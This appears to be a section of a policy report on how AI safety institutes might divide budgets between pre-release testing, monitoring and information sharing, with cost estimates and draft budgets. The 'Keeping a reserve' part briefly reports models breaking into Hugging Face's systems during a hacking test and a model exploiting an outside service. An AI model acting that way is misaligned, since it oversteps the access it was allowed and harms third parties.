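Capability monitoring should still be among the first things an institute funds in almost any budget, because it is cheap and helps the institute choose its other work. Monitoring the social effects of AI is a much larger job, and an institute would do best to help statistics offices and regulators with it.

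### Sharing first

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues for making better use of "adaptation buffers", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a leading model and when it spreads to models that almost anyone can use. For hacking, this is roughly the 4-to-7-month lag that AISI measured. Toner considers using this time more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop the spread.

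*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that controlling models becomes harder as more developers can build them, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. It recommends helping society to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects to relying on a single point of control, because the whole defence fails if that point does. It warns that governments that neglect resilience may later need more burdensome and less effective measures.

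Defenders can adapt only if warnings reach them. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warns that a researcher might reveal a dangerous ability online before anyone has prepared, or a company might stay silent to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. The memo also found that the Commerce Department office receiving mandatory reports of dangerous abilities had neither the task nor the resources to coordinate a response. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, similarly treats awareness of AI developments and the ability to respond to incidents as separate capacities that governments have to build.

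The US government has moved some way towards this view. Lawfare describes an older dispute between people who wanted testing before release and people who wanted little government involvement, followed by new interest in sharing information between AI companies and government cybersecurity programmes.

The best reply to those who would share first is that a warning has little value when its recipients have no defence. A utility can update its software within a few months, but no hospital can develop and stockpile a vaccine against an unknown pathogen in that time. For biological misuse of closed models, an institute will usually avert more harm by helping the developer strengthen its safeguards than by issuing warnings. The case for sharing first is much stronger for hacking with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards on these models. Much of the disagreement between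 the three camps arises because they have different dangers in mind.

### What medicine and transport can teach

Older safety agencies have faced a similar choice between checking products in advance and watching them in use, and Stein and colleagues summarise some of the evidence. The Food and Drug Administration links doctors' reports about individual patients with population data, which helps it add warning labels or, in extreme cases, withdraw a drug. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when each report leads to a standard corrective action. Investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

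The most relevant result here is from transport, where countries that investigate accidents but can't afford the repairs may gain little from knowing the cause. An AI safety institute therefore has reason to spend some of its monitoring and information-sharing budget on follow-up, including checking whether repairs worked.

This evidence doesn't give a ratio for splitting resources between testing and monitoring. Drug agencies do both, and they can refuse to approve a product, which most AI safety institutes can't. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that drug regulators know fairly well how people will use a medicine, while developers release general-purpose models for uses that nobody has listed.

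### Does the computing allowance cover deep tests?

The 8 percent IFP allows for computing is about $5 million a year in its full plan. That would pay for more than 100 of the large hacking tests priced earlier, at the maximum price of $46,800 per model. Irregular's most expensive challenges cost nearly $100 per attempt. Even if every attempt cost that much, $5 million would cover 64 tests.

Longer attempts would use up the allowance quickly. AISI found that the latest models kept improving with token budgets of more than 100 million. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens. At the earlier maximum price of $1.20 per million tokens, a billion-token attempt would cost $1,200. Running all 780 attempts at that length would cost $936,000, so the allowance would cover only five models.

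An institute could reserve the billion-token budget for the six hardest tasks. Ten attempts at each would add $72,000, so the total would be $118,800 per model, or about $3 million for 25 models. If a second risk area needed equally long tests, the total would rise to $5.9 million and exceed the 8 percent allowance. The allowance is therefore enough for deep hacking tests, but not for very long attempts in several areas.

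The stopping tool described earlier could reduce these costs somewhat, but more computing can't replace expert time. In 2024, AISI said its expert red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once because the work took so much human effort.

### Draft budgets for three institutes

The drafts below use IFP's rate of $350,000 per post, plus 10 percent for overheads. Each team of five testers is assumed to work 45 weeks a year, with half of that time spent building tests and a fifth kept free for unplanned work. That leaves 13.5 weeks for planned tests. At the earlier average of 2.8 team-weeks per model in each risk area, two teams could test nine models a year in one area, and 16 teams could test 19 models a year in four areas.

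| | $3m | $15m | $84m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing posts | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Monitoring posts | 3 | 9 | 35 |
| Sharing posts | 2 | 6 | 29 |
| Leadership and support posts | 1 | 5 | 22 |
| Staff and overheads | $2.3m | $11.6m | $63.9m |
| Computing | $0.2m | $1m | $6m |
| Contracts and grants | $0.2m | $0.9m | $6m |
| Unassigned money | $0.3m | $1.5m | $8.1m |
| Models tested before release each year | 0 | 9, for hacking only | 19, in four risk areas |
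| Public models measured each year | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Measurement interval | Every six months for local tests | On release for leading models; quarterly for trends | On release for leading models; every two months for trends |

In the worked example, an institute with $3 million does best to fund sharing alone, because the fixed costs of monitoring and sharing together would use the whole budget. The draft still includes monitoring, since an institute can use free software and borrow another country's test tasks. Its three monitoring staff would test public models in local languages and on local systems. They would rely on larger institutes to track the general trend in hacking, because measuring it every six months could miss the whole warning period.

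The $15 million institute tests before release in only one risk area, so it pays for one set of specialists and reuses the same tasks for monitoring. Hacking is a suitable area because automatic scoring works well and open-weight models follow within months. If developers withdrew access, the ten testers could work on public models the next day. At the maximum price, $1 million would cover the longest tests for eight of the nine models. The institute would leave biology to a larger partner or another agency, and should say so publicly.

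With $84 million, an institute can cover several risk areas and still have enough people to explain the results. The draft's 115 testing and monitoring posts are close to the 109 that IFP's rates imply for similar work. Its $6 million for computing assumes that only two of the four areas need the longest tests. If all four did, computing for 19 models would cost about $9 million. The draft also leaves out the cost of a secure facility. The Federation of American Scientists suggests borrowing classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories in the first six months and starting construction after about a year.

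The largest institute should measure trends more often because it can afford large token budgets, and measured growth is faster with them. For models released over the past year, AISI found that hacking ability grew about 60 percent faster when it allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. At that faster rate, the 4.7-month doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months, so the ability could double between quarterly measurements. Measuring every two months would limit growth between measurements to about 1.6-fold.

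### Keeping a reserve

The UK institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It can do this only if some staff are free when an unexpected advance occurs. The UK institute reported on Mythos Preview within a week, which it couldn't have done if every specialist had been committed for months.

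Several surprises can also come at once. UK AISI had its own testing incident in July 2026, within a week of publishing the Kimi K3 assessment. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. On 6 August, Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. An institute might have wanted to investigate the companies' incidents while its security staff were busy with its own.

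The drafts therefore leave about 10 percent of the money and a fifth of testers' time unassigned. The spare time is more important than the spare money, because an institute can't hire a specialist with a security clearance in a week. Even a fifth may be too little, since a burst of releases from one developer overloaded all three teams in the earlier queue example. The institute should decide in advance which planned work it would stop first, such as repeat tests of older models.

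An institute can also arrange outside help in advance. IFP notes that other federal agencies could buy evaluations from the US center, giving it extra money during busy periods. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether a national computing reserve could provide extra capacity in an AI crisis. Its memo also proposes letting the center's director put urgent warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. Without such a route to senior officials, the results of a rapid test could still arrive too late to affect a decision.

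If nothing unexpected happens, the institute can spend the unassigned money near the end of the year on something that needs no permanent staff, such as harder test tasks from outside specialists.

### Signs that the split is wrong

An institute can check its split by recording, for every important finding, when it was ready, who received it, what they did and whether the repair worked. After a year, this record would give rough estimates of the two chances in the decision rule. The thresholds below are suggestions.

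| Sign | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients act on fewer than half of serious findings within three months | Nobody follows up, or the recipient can't make the repair | Move staff from new tests to follow-up |
| Leading models pass the hardest tests | The institute runs tests but builds too few | Spend more on harder tasks |
| A new model is more than one doubling above the trend | Measurements are too rare, or token budgets too small | Measure more often and retest with more tokens |
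| Experts find dangers that automated tests missed | Quick tests are too shallow | Test fewer models in more depth |
| Most tests cover models that developers happened to offer | Developers are setting the institute's priorities | Spend more on monitoring public models |
| The reserve runs out by midyear | Planned work leaves too little room for surprises | Drop a low-priority project |

Bova and colleagues describe two problems that such a record might miss. Under a tight deadline, people may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then look for evidence to justify dismissing it. Developers may also report a model's risk only after adding safeguards, which makes the model look safe even if the safeguards are new and unproven. The record should therefore include dismissed warnings and the reasons for dismissing them, as well as results from before and after the developer added safeguards.

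The institute should be careful about moving people because of one bad quarter. If recipients normally act on half of its findings and it sends out ten in a quarter, there is a 17 percent chance that they will act on three or fewer by luck alone. The chance of this happening two quarters in a row is only 3 percent. But if a recipient ignores even one warning about a severe danger, someone should call them that day.
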